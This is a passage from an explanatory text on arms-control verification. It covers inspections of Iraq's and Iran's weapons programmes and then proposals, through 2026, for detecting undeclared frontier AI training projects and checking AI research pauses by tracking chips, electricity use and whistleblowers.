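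In autumn 1994 the inspectors had compared what Iraq had bought with what it said it needed. Bacteria grow in a nutrient called growth medium, which hospitals use in small amounts to diagnose infections. In 1988 an Iraqi government purchasing office had imported nearly 39,000 kilograms of it. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals and that somebody had ordered too much by mistake. But by Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year:

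39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg a year = 195 years' supply

The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for four or five years, so the hospitals could have used about 1,000 kilograms of it before the guarantee ran out. It also came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, although medium spoils soon after opening and hospitals normally buy packs of a kilogram or less. The types in the shipment were suitable for growing anthrax and botulinum bacteria and did not include those that hospitals use most.

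Growth medium is highly dual-use, so an import of 200 kilograms would have shown nothing. The comparison worked because Iraq had given a specific explanation that inspectors could check against numbers. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat, which did make vaccines, could have explained an import of 39 tonnes much more easily.

Iraqi officials told the inspectors that the growth medium and the records had been lost in the 1991 uprisings. UN officials called this excuse "a joke" in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Concealing Biological Arms Effort, U.N. Says*. The Iraqis also produced paperwork that turned out to be forged. According to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, the evidence emerged when at least two Security Council members were pressing to lift trade sanctions, and it convinced them that Iraq was hiding a major programme.

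On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological weapon agents in bulk, but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then withdrew its latest declaration and admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with the agents. The first admission was therefore largely due to evidence about the growth medium, while the second depended on an insider.

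The same accounting could not establish that Iraq had stopped. Iraq said it had destroyed its germ weapons in secret in 1991. In 1999 the United Nations inspectors reported that they could not draw up a balance because they had no firm figures for what Iraq had made or what it had destroyed. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* puts all imports of growth medium before 1991 at 42 tonnes, of which inspectors found 22 tonnes unused. According to the Commonwealth Institute, about 2,160 kilograms, roughly 5% of those imports, were still unaccounted for by 2003. Either poor records or a hidden stock could explain a gap of that size.

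### The aluminium tubes

The inspectors left Iraq at the end of 1998. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq*, American intelligence told Congress in 1999 that it had no direct evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its programmes, but thought it likely because of the country's past behaviour.

In March 2001 analysts learned that Iraq was trying to buy a very large number of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed they were rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which has the US government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were bodies for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. In an official estimate in October 2002, most agencies sided with the CIA and called the tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The WMD Commission examined their reasons:

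| Feature of the tubes | Why it seemed to point to centrifuges | What the analysts could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Strong and associated with nuclear use | Fourteen countries used it in rockets, and Iraq had declared in 1996 that it did too |
| Thick walls | US Army experts thought them wrong for rockets | The tubes in Iraq's existing rockets had exactly the same dimensions |
| Very tight manufacturing tolerances | Excessive for a rocket | They were looser than in Iraq's earlier centrifuges, and inexperienced engineers often demand too much precision when copying a design |
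| Price of up to $17.50 each | A sign of high priority | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 without the tight tolerances |

The tubes would also have made poor centrifuges. Iraq's prototype from before the Gulf War could do four to five times as much enrichment as a machine built from one of the tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such machines to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, far more than any country pursuing a secret bomb had operated.

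The UN inspectors had exposed the biological weapons programme by comparing a purchase with Iraq's explanation for it. The same comparison would have shown that the tubes were for rockets. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but in September 2002 the agency turned the idea down because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

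Some evidence did not fit the rocket explanation neatly. Shortly before the 2003 war, for example, Iraq was accepting lower-quality tubes from its own factories while still trying to import better ones. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion, attributed this mostly to bureaucracy and to engineers' fear of their superiors. It found no sign of a plan to use the tubes in centrifuges.

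The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on other purchases, activity at suspect sites, the reassembly of former nuclear staff and a report that Iraq was seeking uranium in Niger. That report later proved to be based on forged documents. One of the department's analysts denied political pressure but told the commission that the department had not wanted to contradict the nuclear claim just before a war.

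### The tanker trucks

In the same estimate, the agencies wrote that Iraq probably had 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons, much of it made within the past year. They relied mainly on satellite photographs of about eleven sites, including ammunition depots, where they saw a distinctive kind of tanker truck. Iraq had used such trucks when moving chemical weapons in the late 1980s. At some sites analysts also noticed unusual guards or freshly levelled soil. They then reasoned in three steps:

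1. The trucks indicated that chemical weapons were present.
2. There were so many trucks that the army must already have received the weapons.
3. For the army to have them, Iraq must have resumed production.

If each of the three steps had a 70% chance of being right, assuming the one before it was right, the whole chain would have had a 34% chance of being right. The commission criticised analysts for failing to carry the uncertainty of each step into the next. It also noted that the tankers might have been there to supply water or fight fires. The Iraq Survey Group searched the two most suspicious sites and found no chemical weapons at either.

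Analysts also believed that truck movements had increased since March 2002, the month American satellites began photographing Baghdad and the suspect sites much more often. If trucks visit a depot one day in five, ten photographs taken on different days will show them about twice, and 25 will show them about five times, even though the traffic is the same. The analysts should have counted sightings per photograph, but this would not have helped at the Al Musayyib barracks, one of the most important sites, because satellites had not regularly photographed it before and there was no earlier rate to compare.

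Some analysts did not know how much satellite coverage had increased. The commission therefore could not rule out that the apparent growth of Iraq's chemical stockpile was at least partly due to the United States taking more pictures.

### What Iraq had kept

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its enrichment work in 1991, and that it had not resumed chemical weapons production. But the group also concluded that Saddam had not given up on having these weapons, and that he meant to return to chemical weapons once sanctions ended and conditions were favourable.

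Saddam Hussein's government kept some of the people it would have needed to restart the nuclear programme. Many of the scientists who had worked on electromagnetic enrichment moved to other state jobs that could preserve their skills. In the late 1990s, when Iraq had more oil money, Saddam raised salaries at the organisations that employed them and set up joint programmes with universities. But many others had already left the country, and the Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq's ability to restart the programme had steadily declined.

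American analysts had noticed Iraq's effort to keep its nuclear staff together, but they were wrong to treat it as a sign that the programme had restarted. Saddam's hope of restarting it one day was enough to explain the jobs and the pay rises.

Access to Iraq's written plans might not have settled the question. The group found no formal written plan for reviving the weapons after sanctions; Saddam's subordinates knew what he wanted from years of working with him and from occasional remarks. Insiders could also be honestly mistaken. Iraqi generals and senior defence officials told the group they had believed there was a plan to use chemical weapons, though none of them knew anything about it. A spy who accurately reported their belief in 2002 would still have been wrong about the weapons.

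The private interviews that the Security Council ordered in November 2002 produced little. Hans Blix, who headed the UN's biological, chemical and missile inspectors, told the council on 7 March 2003 that they had asked 38 people for private interviews and that ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. The inspectors had not yet taken anyone abroad for questioning. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

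### Iran's work on weapon design

A nuclear weapon needs a design as well as enriched uranium. In the usual design, explosives around a uranium core must go off almost simultaneously and squeeze it evenly, and a source of neutrons must start the chain reaction at the right moment. Engineers can develop much of this on a computer or by using other metals in place of bomb-grade uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency mainly measures nuclear material, so it has little to measure in such research.

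The agency published its evidence on Iran in November 2011 and gave a final assessment in December 2015. It had several kinds of indicator:

| Indicator | Evidence | Iran's answer, or another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | A military research centre, followed by the AMAD Plan, with projects on explosives, uranium and a missile warhead | Iran denied that the AMAD Plan had existed |
| Named scientists | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who ran the plan, and a foreign explosives expert who had worked in a nuclear weapons programme | The foreign expert also knew how to make tiny industrial diamonds with explosives |
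| Purchases and personnel training | High-speed cameras, fast electronic switches and neutron sources; courses on subjects such as shock waves | Civilian industry and ordinary armies use some of the same equipment and knowledge |
| Documents | More than 1,000 pages, including studies for fitting a new payload into a missile | Iran called much of this material forged |
| Test sites | Reports of a large steel chamber for explosives tests at Parchin, a military site near Tehran | Iran said the building stored chemicals for making explosives |

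The way the work was organised was probably the most informative indicator. An oil company may need precise detonators, and an army designs missile warheads, but few legitimate projects would put detonators, neutron sources and a missile payload under one management.

US intelligence agencies used the end of that organisation to date the end of the programme. In November 2007 they stated with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003, but with only moderate confidence that it had not restarted the programme by mid-2007. Two years earlier they had expressed high confidence that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons. The published summary does not describe the evidence, but the New York Times reported that the agencies had obtained notes in which Iranian officers complained about the halt. Analysts had considered whether Iran might have planted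 the material and thought it unlikely.

Officers' private remarks were much better evidence of a halt than photographs of quiet buildings, since a programme might have moved. But many readers missed a footnote in the estimate that defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret work on uranium. The definition excluded Iran's declared enrichment plants, which continued to expand. Critics of the estimate thought this made the halt much less reassuring, because enriched uranium is usually harder to obtain than a workable design.

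In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency similarly concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and that some activities had continued afterwards, but it found no credible sign of any after 2009. It judged that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. The agency also acknowledged that the type of detonator Iran had developed had growing civilian and conventional military uses.

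Direct inspection contributed little at Parchin because it came late. Satellite photographs from 2012 onwards showed workers demolishing structures and removing soil. When Iran allowed sampling in September 2015, the chamber was not there, and the agency found only two particles of what seemed to be processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material at the site.

In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive of documents and discs from a warehouse in Tehran. David Albright, an American physicist who has studied the archive, argues that Iran had got further than the agency realised. The archive came from a government that wanted to discredit Iran, but inspectors could check part of it. In 2020 they took samples at two places connected with the old programme and found traces of uranium at both, though they could not have checked a computer simulation by sampling.

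### Section T

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers addressed design work in Section T of its first annex. Iran promised not to engage in four kinds of activity:

- designing, acquiring or using computer models of nuclear explosive devices;
- developing or using systems that set off explosives at many points, if suitable for a nuclear device;
- developing or using certain high-speed and X-ray cameras suitable for developing such a device;
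- developing or using neutron sources driven by explosives, or special materials for them.

Section T banned the preparations themselves, as the Treaty of Versailles had banned the General Staff. The deal's Joint Commission, on which all the parties sat, could approve the explosives systems and cameras for other purposes, subject to monitoring. But the word "suitable" left room for argument, because an engineer would have to judge whether a camera for studying ordinary shells was good enough for nuclear work.

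Section T did not specify how anyone would check these promises. In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general, told Reuters that his tools were limited. Iran had agreed elsewhere in the deal to make declarations or give access, he said, but he saw no such commitment in Section T. Russia said that checking compliance with the section was outside the agency's mandate. The United States disagreed, and Nikki Haley, its ambassador to the UN, argued that a promise nobody could enforce was empty.

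Albright and Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's inspections, wanted Iran to declare its relevant equipment and let inspectors visit it. Supporters of the existing text pointed to another part of the deal, which let the agency request access to an undeclared site if it suspected violations there. If Iran objected, the procedure could take 24 days. That might be fast enough to find uranium dust, which is hard to remove completely, but Iran could easily delete a computer model in that time. Routine visits without a specific suspicion would also have exposed Iran's conventional weapons research, which the deal allowed. The parties had announced no solution when the United States left the deal in May 2018.

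In 2024 Axios reported that American and Israeli intelligence had seen signs of computer modelling in Iran that might help to design a nuclear weapon. Washington raised its concerns privately, and Iran replied that its policy had not changed. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that American agencies still judged Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Three months later Israel attacked, saying that Iran had taken steps towards one.

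### What inspectors can say in late 2026

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its checks when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month. By November they had returned to many undamaged sites (IAEA 2025). Iran then cancelled the arrangement it had signed in Cairo for restoring inspections, according to the agency's latest report, as published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. The United States and Israel attacked again from 28 February 2026.

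The inspectors now have access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant and depend on remote monitoring elsewhere. In October 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that the agency had detected no repair or rebuilding at the damaged sites since June 2025. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* quotes his warning that "nothing replaces access". Inspectors would expect to see an empty ruin at Natanz whether Iran had stopped enriching or had moved the work underground somewhere else.

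The IAEA is also watching places connected with Iran's former undeclared programme, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. Satellites can show whether vehicles have returned to an old explosives range, but not whether someone in a Tehran office is running a simulation. Because the 2015 deal is defunct, inspectors cannot invoke its Section T.

On 13 November the agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* gives the missing quantities as 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. With further enrichment, the highly enriched uranium would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's usual measure. In March the agency estimated that a little over 200 kilograms of it was at Isfahan, with more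 at Natanz, according to Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026), but nobody has been able to check.

IAEA inspectors don't know the exact location of one declared plant and cannot tell whether it contains uranium. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in a tunnel complex where satellites have photographed vehicles.

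The United States is instead offering people up to $20 million, and possibly relocation, for information about Iran's nuclear work. This is close to Szilard's idea of protecting informants, but the offer comes from one of the countries bombing Iran. Iran called the reward appalling and suggested that it might tempt the agency's own inspectors to spy. Grossi replied that the agency would try to protect confidential information.

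### Three errors of inference

American analysts in 2002 repeatedly mistook one source for several. An Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The US Defense Department circulated almost 100 reports from him without checking whether he was truthful. Three other informants, who supplied one report each, seemed to confirm the story, but the department had already labelled one of them a fabricator, and Curveball's claims also turned out to be false.

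Curveball's claims about Iraq's biological weapons also influenced judgements about its chemical weapons. One CIA analyst told the WMD Commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons rested on confidence about biological ones. Three of the reports about uranium from Niger also shared a source, since they came from one foreign service and went back to the same forged documents. More than ten governments gave the IAEA information about Iran, and outsiders cannot tell how many had copied from one another. The agency's own interviews, samples and procurement records provided a partial check.

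Analysts made a second mistake by reading the lack of evidence as concealment. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story and counted it in favour of the centrifuge theory. This reversed the effect a denial should normally have. Suppose an analyst gives the theory a 50% chance, and a guilty Iraq would confess 2% of the time while an innocent Iraq never would. A denial should then lower the estimate slightly, to 49.5%. A denial could raise the estimate only if a guilty country were more likely than an innocent one to deny the charge. The rocket explanation deserved more weight than a bare denial because analysts could check it against a rocket Iraq had declared six years earlier.

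The suspicion was reasonable, since Iraq had hidden an entire enrichment programme before 1991. But the better a search is, the more reassuring it should be when it finds nothing. The absence of centrifuges in satellite images from 2001 was very weak evidence that Iraq had none. Between November 2002 and March 2003, UN inspectors made hundreds of visits and found no stockpiles, which should have changed the estimates much more than it did.

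The third error was to treat capability as intent. All the agencies agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and many CIA and Defense Department analysts took that as evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. Estimates of Iraq's chemical stockpile also rested largely on what it could have made from ingredients that inspectors had not accounted for. The 2007 estimate on Iran avoided this mistake by separating weapon design from declared enrichment.

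All three errors are possible in judging Iran's missing uranium. A dozen news stories about the 440 kilograms rely on the same agency reports, and the quantity shows only what Iran might be able to build. Iran's refusal to disclose the location is ambiguous, because a government making a bomb would hide the uranium, but so would one that expected another air raid to target it. Iran's deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The agency's governing board did not need to decide between these explanations when it voted 23 to 3 in September to refer Iran to the Security Council, because Iran's safeguards agreement obliges it to account for the uranium whatever its reason for hiding it.

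## Finding an undeclared AI project from outside, 2023–2026

Since 2023 several groups of researchers have worked out how governments might check compliance with a limit on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models). No international agreement sets such a limit. If one did, verifiers who checked only declared sites could miss a hidden project, as inspectors in Iraq did before 1991.

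A frontier AI project is bigger than a nuclear design office. Training, the computation that produces an AI model from data, takes thousands of specialised chips running for months if the model is to compete with the best.

### What a large project needs

The chips sit in a data centre, which also needs power lines, cooling equipment, fast cables and people to run it. Researchers have to write the training code, and somebody has to collect the data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, rated these resources by how far their use is confined to large-scale AI and by how much physical space they take up:

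| Resource | Confined to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Largely | Large |
| Training methods | Largely | Small |
| Training data | Partly | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Partly | Medium |
| Electricity | Partly, in some cases | Large |
| Cooling water | No | Varies |

Only chips are both relatively easy to detect and a good sign of an AI project. A training method may be worth billions, but it fits on a memory stick, and a power line is easy to see but could serve almost anything. The main proposals therefore try to account for chips and use the other resources as clues to where the chips are. Melman judged missile parts by much the same criteria.

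### A hundred thousand chips

The H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, is an old chip by now, but researchers still use it as a unit of computing. It draws 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling nearly double that, so 1.3 kilowatts per chip is a reasonable working figure:

100,000 chips × 1.3 kW = 130,000 kW = 130 megawatts (MW)

An average American home uses about 1.2 kilowatts, so this data centre would need as much electricity as a small city. It would almost certainly need its own substation and high-voltage lines, which would be hard to hide, as would its heat. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that even public satellite images show the lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power.

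By 2026 a site of 130 MW is no longer exceptional. In 2025 Meta announced a 1,000 MW data centre in Ohio, enough for about 770,000 H100s. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had about 500 data centres above 10 MW, each with enough power for at least 7,700 H100s. The number has surely grown since. Most were used for ordinary work such as storing files and running websites, so an analyst who finds another could explain it innocently in many ways.

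A large site therefore shows that somebody is computing on a large scale, but not for what purpose. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions with an existing one or forecast the weather. Fluctuations in power consumption may help distinguish training from everyday use, but Baker and colleagues consider this method too coarse to check most rules. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect the distinction to be difficult to make if a government is trying to disguise the work, unless inspectors can also see some of the code. Inspectors in Field Test 34 faced a similar problem.

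Scher and Thiergart suggest making permitted sites physically unsuitable for training, much as the Soviet Union promised to alter its tanker aircraft so that they could not bomb. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip that answers a question in text sends little. Inspectors could confirm that the chips are in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside, but they could do so only at sites they know about.

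### How small a forbidden cluster could be

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop the development of AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. Their draft treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Several existing models exceed the ban's limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as many operations.

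The draft would also require any computing power greater than that of 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. This avoids having to determine what the computers are for, as the 1972 missile-defence treaty did for radars. A hidden data centre above the limit would be a violation even if it were used only for weather forecasting.

The authors rated how useful each detection method would be for clusters of different sizes, if one country were checking another. In this table the power figures use the 1.3 kilowatts above, and the rest comes from the draft:

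| H100s or equivalent | Power | Time to reach the banned 10²⁴ | Satellite and aerial images | Power monitoring | Deadline for registering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Day 10 |
| 100 | 130 kW | 117 days | Not useful | Not useful | Day 100 |
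| 16 | 21 kW | 2 years | Not useful | Not useful | Year 2 |

These ratings are the authors' judgement, not test results. If they are about right, remote monitoring becomes unreliable between 10,000 and 1,000 chips, and a cluster of 1,000 could break the ban in under two weeks. Satellites would do much better under a looser agreement that covered only the largest training runs.

### Images and electricity

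In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues put remote sensing first among the methods a country could use without anyone's permission. They considered infrared images especially promising because a data centre that looks like a warehouse still gives off heat.

Many factories also draw as much power as a large data centre. Suppose a country has 1,000 industrial sites that draw more than 10 MW, and one of them is a hidden data centre. If analysts flag 90% of hidden data centres and 5% of ordinary sites, they will flag about 50 ordinary sites and probably the hidden one. Each flagged site has only about a 2% chance of being the data centre.

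A visit could settle each case quickly because server racks look nothing like a smelter. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter. Visits are less conclusive for biological weapons, where they can leave a facility's purpose in doubt. But a government might refuse to open a military base for reasons unrelated to AI, which would leave the verifier with the 2%.

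Missed violations are harder to estimate. Scher and colleagues think it unlikely that any large data centre now runs on buried power lines, because burying them would take a long time and satellites would detect the work. Baker and colleagues are more doubtful about satellites. They worry about concealed sites and the growing success of decentralised training, which spreads the work on one model across many smaller data centres, so no single building looks unusual.

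Power records are a partly separate source of evidence. Economists have compared China's reported growth with its electricity use to see whether the growth figures were exaggerated, and Wasil and colleagues think governments could also use electricity data to look for data centres. They could install meters if the host agreed, or obtain grid data by espionage if it didn't. But a new factory or a cold winter also raises demand, and meters can be inaccurate. A 5% error at a declared 130 MW site is 6.5 MW, enough to power 5,000 chips. At the rate in the draft treaty's table, those chips would reach the banned total in a little over two days. Wasil and colleagues concede that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

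### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. They give four reasons: distributed training lets many data centres act as one, covert sites may be hard to detect, chips are closer to the activity that an agreement would regulate, and the supply chain is narrow. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and they depend on lithography machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. Inspectors could count the machines at a chip factory to work out its maximum output, then track the chips from there.

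For chips already in use, Scher and colleagues propose that governments collect several years of sales records from chip makers, server companies and distributors, and compare them with what owners declare. UN inspectors in Iraq used a similar method with growth medium. Checking sales records is probably the best indirect method for AI, and the draft rates it very useful down to 16 chips. Scher and colleagues argue that even a secret government project will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

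The method needs an accurate total, which the Allied commissions in Germany never had. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped about half a million H100s in 2023 and would ship 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. If verifiers lost track of 5% of two million chips, about the share of growth medium still missing in Iraq, 100,000 chips would be unaccounted for, as many as in the 130 MW example.

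The actual gap may be larger. Scher and colleagues believe smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, a wide range because so little is known. They also point out that the number of missing chips matters more than the percentage, because new production could make those chips a tiny share of the world's computing without making them any less able to train a forbidden model.

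Many chips would go missing for innocent reasons. Some break, owners resell others, and small companies close without leaving good records. To reduce these false alarms, the draft treaty suggests that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction. It also proposes a software update that would make chips report their location, but the authors accept that owners could decline to install it and that a government could probably defeat it.

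Customs records can reveal a sudden rise in imports of chips or cooling equipment. Wasil and colleagues cite Blue Lantern, a US programme that checks who is buying American military equipment before export and how they use it afterwards. Customs records miss chips that a country makes for itself, and during an investment boom they produce many false alarms because imports are rising everywhere.

Spending can help reveal an undeclared project, but a government may be able to hide a good deal of it. At the draft treaty's figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 100,000 would cost over $3 billion, and banks could report purchases of that size. But Burkhead thought American officials could readily hide $100 million in 1958. That is roughly $1.1 billion today, enough for about 35,000 H100s, not counting the building and electricity. Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which a bank's report of suspicious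 payments exposed an international bribery scheme. Such reports are more promising for catching a company than for catching a finance ministry. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement because organisations can forge documents, though forging them takes accomplices.

### Employees who might talk

The public credits for OpenAI's GPT-4 list 287 contributors, Meta's Llama 3 529, and Google's Gemini 1,254. These numbers leave out most of the people who build, maintain and supply data centres. Baker and colleagues expect that officials, accountants and lawyers would also know about a hidden site, as would anyone who helped divert chips from a declared one.

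Whistleblower programmes, interviews and espionage are three proposed ways to reach people who may know about an undeclared AI project. In a whistleblower programme, companies would regularly send relevant employees to a building that the verifier controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. Employees could use a computer to compare their company's declarations with what they knew of the work. Both sides would supervise the computer, but neither could see the screen. The parties would agree on the questions in advance to protect trade secrets.

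This gives employees more privacy than interviews under the Chemical Weapons Convention do, and leaves no letters for a hostile government to intercept. But the visits rely on lists of declared employees, which would omit people at an undeclared site. Baker and colleagues suggest using publications and social media to look for missing specialists. Like Feld's census of scientists, this would probably miss recruits who had never published.

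Suppliers are more promising, because even a secret site needs equipment from companies that also do ordinary business. But large suppliers are hard to check through interviews. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced AI chips, and Amazon's cloud computing business each have around 100,000 employees. If 20 of 100,000 employees know about a diversion and verifiers interview 1,000 at random, they have an 18% chance of interviewing at least one of the 20. Even then, the interview would help only if that person disclosed the diversion or lied unconvincingly.

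Wasil and colleagues are encouraged by an American programme that rewards people who report financial fraud. Three whistleblowers revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. Rewards can also attract false reports, so Baker and colleagues would pay only when other evidence confirms the claim. The comparison with fraud is limited because the American government wanted to catch Merrill Lynch and could protect the whistleblowers. An engineer who exposes a government's own secret project may first need asylum.

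Interviews could catch people who don't intend to reveal anything, because a group that has to lie may contradict itself. Honest people may also contradict each other if they remember a project differently. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detectors would help but recommend against developing them, since governments could abuse them.

Spies and intercepted messages need no cooperation from the host. They may produce the best evidence, as they apparently did in 2007 with the notes of Iranian officers. But other countries cannot easily check this evidence, and an agency that reveals it may lose the source.

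### Combining the indicators

The four proposals differ in what they try to find and how small a violation they hope to catch:

| Proposal | What it aims to detect | Scale | What the authors concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Unauthorised data centres and training runs | No fixed size; remote methods suit large sites | No method is foolproof, and remote ones may miss software violations and determined concealment |
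| Scher and Thiergart | The location of AI chips, and large training runs on known chips | Possibly data centres of around 5,000 chips or fewer | Most methods need years of development, and the monitored country must cooperate to some extent |
| Baker and colleagues | False declarations and undeclared computing | Thousands of chips over several months | Nobody has yet built or tested many of the technical methods, and the value of the human ones is unclear |
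| Scher and colleagues | Every cluster outside monitored facilities | More than 16 H100s | Governments lack the political will, and new training methods could undermine the limits |

Wasil and colleagues listed ten methods for finding undeclared AI projects in 2024. Five need no permission: satellites, whistleblowers, power data, customs data and financial records. Three need inspectors inside data centres, chip factories or AI companies, and two need new features in the chips. They compare the combined methods to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another.

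Baker and colleagues developed this into six layers, each meant to be able to verify compliance by itself. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and espionage. They did not count satellites, audits and public information as layers because they thought a cheat could clearly get around these methods. They based their assessment on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts.

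The description of the six layers as "largely independent" seems fair when comparing the layers that rely on chips with those that rely on people, but less so among the layers that rely on people. A government that picks loyal staff and tells few of them the purpose weakens whistleblowing, interviews and recruitment by foreign spies together. The Soviet germ-weapons programme probably kept its senior insiders silent in roughly this way.

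Baker and colleagues argue persuasively that even weak detection methods can help, because evading one can increase exposure to another. A government that wants to hide a data centre from satellites needs unusual construction work, which brings in more contractors, any of whom might report it. Satellite monitoring can therefore make the project harder to keep secret even if the images show nothing.

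They also recognise that a government that cheats will choose the weakest point in verification. Suppose verifiers would catch 95% of false declarations about known data centres but only 30% of hidden sites. A government that understood this would build a hidden site, so its chance of being detected would be 30%. Better monitoring of the chips in known data centres would not raise that chance.

Baker and colleagues propose that a verifier with ambiguous evidence first ask for an explanation, then concentrate its checks on the suspicious site, then request more intrusive access. In an extreme case it might demand that the country switch off some or all of its data centres during the investigation. That would stop any violation at declared sites but not at a site nobody had found, and it would cause great disruption if the suspicion was wrong.

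### Whether the advantage will last

Optimism about finding an undeclared project rests on its scale. A project that needs 100,000 chips also needs billions of dollars, a city's worth of electricity and hundreds of people, and its chips come from one of the narrowest supply chains in the world. Ordinary factories don't make advanced AI chips, so a government couldn't spread production through them as Germany could with arms in the 1920s. Scher and colleagues add that governments would sign their proposed treaty only if fear of AI was widespread, in which case more insiders would want to report a violation. This is plausible for a workforce as a whole, but less so for the few people whom a government has chosen because they don't share that fear.

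The main reason for pessimism is that the computation needed keeps falling. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues use, better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years, and its power demand would fall from 13 MW to about half a megawatt. Satellites that could find the larger cluster would have little chance of finding the smaller one. Sudden advances would make detection even harder, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself saved about as much computation as two ordinary years of progress.

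Scher and colleagues would try to stop this by restricting research as well as chips, but research leaves a much smaller footprint. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could prevent violations at a fixed level of ability indefinitely. They see verification more as a way to give governments time to understand a new ability and prepare defences before it spreads. The human indicators may also weaken if AI systems replace people who might have revealed a project.

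Existing chips are the more immediate problem. The best time to hide them is probably before inspection fully starts, as one of Melman's evasion teams concluded about weapons. The draft treaty therefore calls for governments to start tracking chips before they sign. According to the draft, large secret AI sites run by governments probably don't exist yet. If so, an early count could still be nearly complete, but a government that expected a treaty and meant to cheat would also have good reason to start building now.

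## Checking limits on AI research and pauses at known developers, 2025–2026

The big AI developers do not hide their data centres. If governments restricted AI research, or a company promised to pause some of it, a verifier would know where to look but would still have to find out what the chips there were doing.

A data center could look much the same from outside after AI research there stopped. A developer that stopped improving its models would probably keep selling the ones it had, so it would need the same buildings and cooling, and many of the same engineers. Suppose it has 100,000 H100s, with 60,000 serving customers, 30,000 training new models and 10,000 testing research ideas. If it ends the training and uses those 30,000 chips to serve customers, the site still draws about 130 megawatts. If it claims to have ended the research as well but keeps 1,000 chips on it, those chips draw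 about 1.3 megawatts, too little for a power meter with a 5% error to detect.

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction even harder to draw. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, and software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the computation can go into the attempts, and a model uses chips in much the same way whether it is writing a program for practice or for a customer.

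### Scher's 28 mechanisms

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher asks how governments could check a ban on the research itself. He co-wrote the draft treaty that would restrict research as well as chips. He doesn't say exactly which research to ban.

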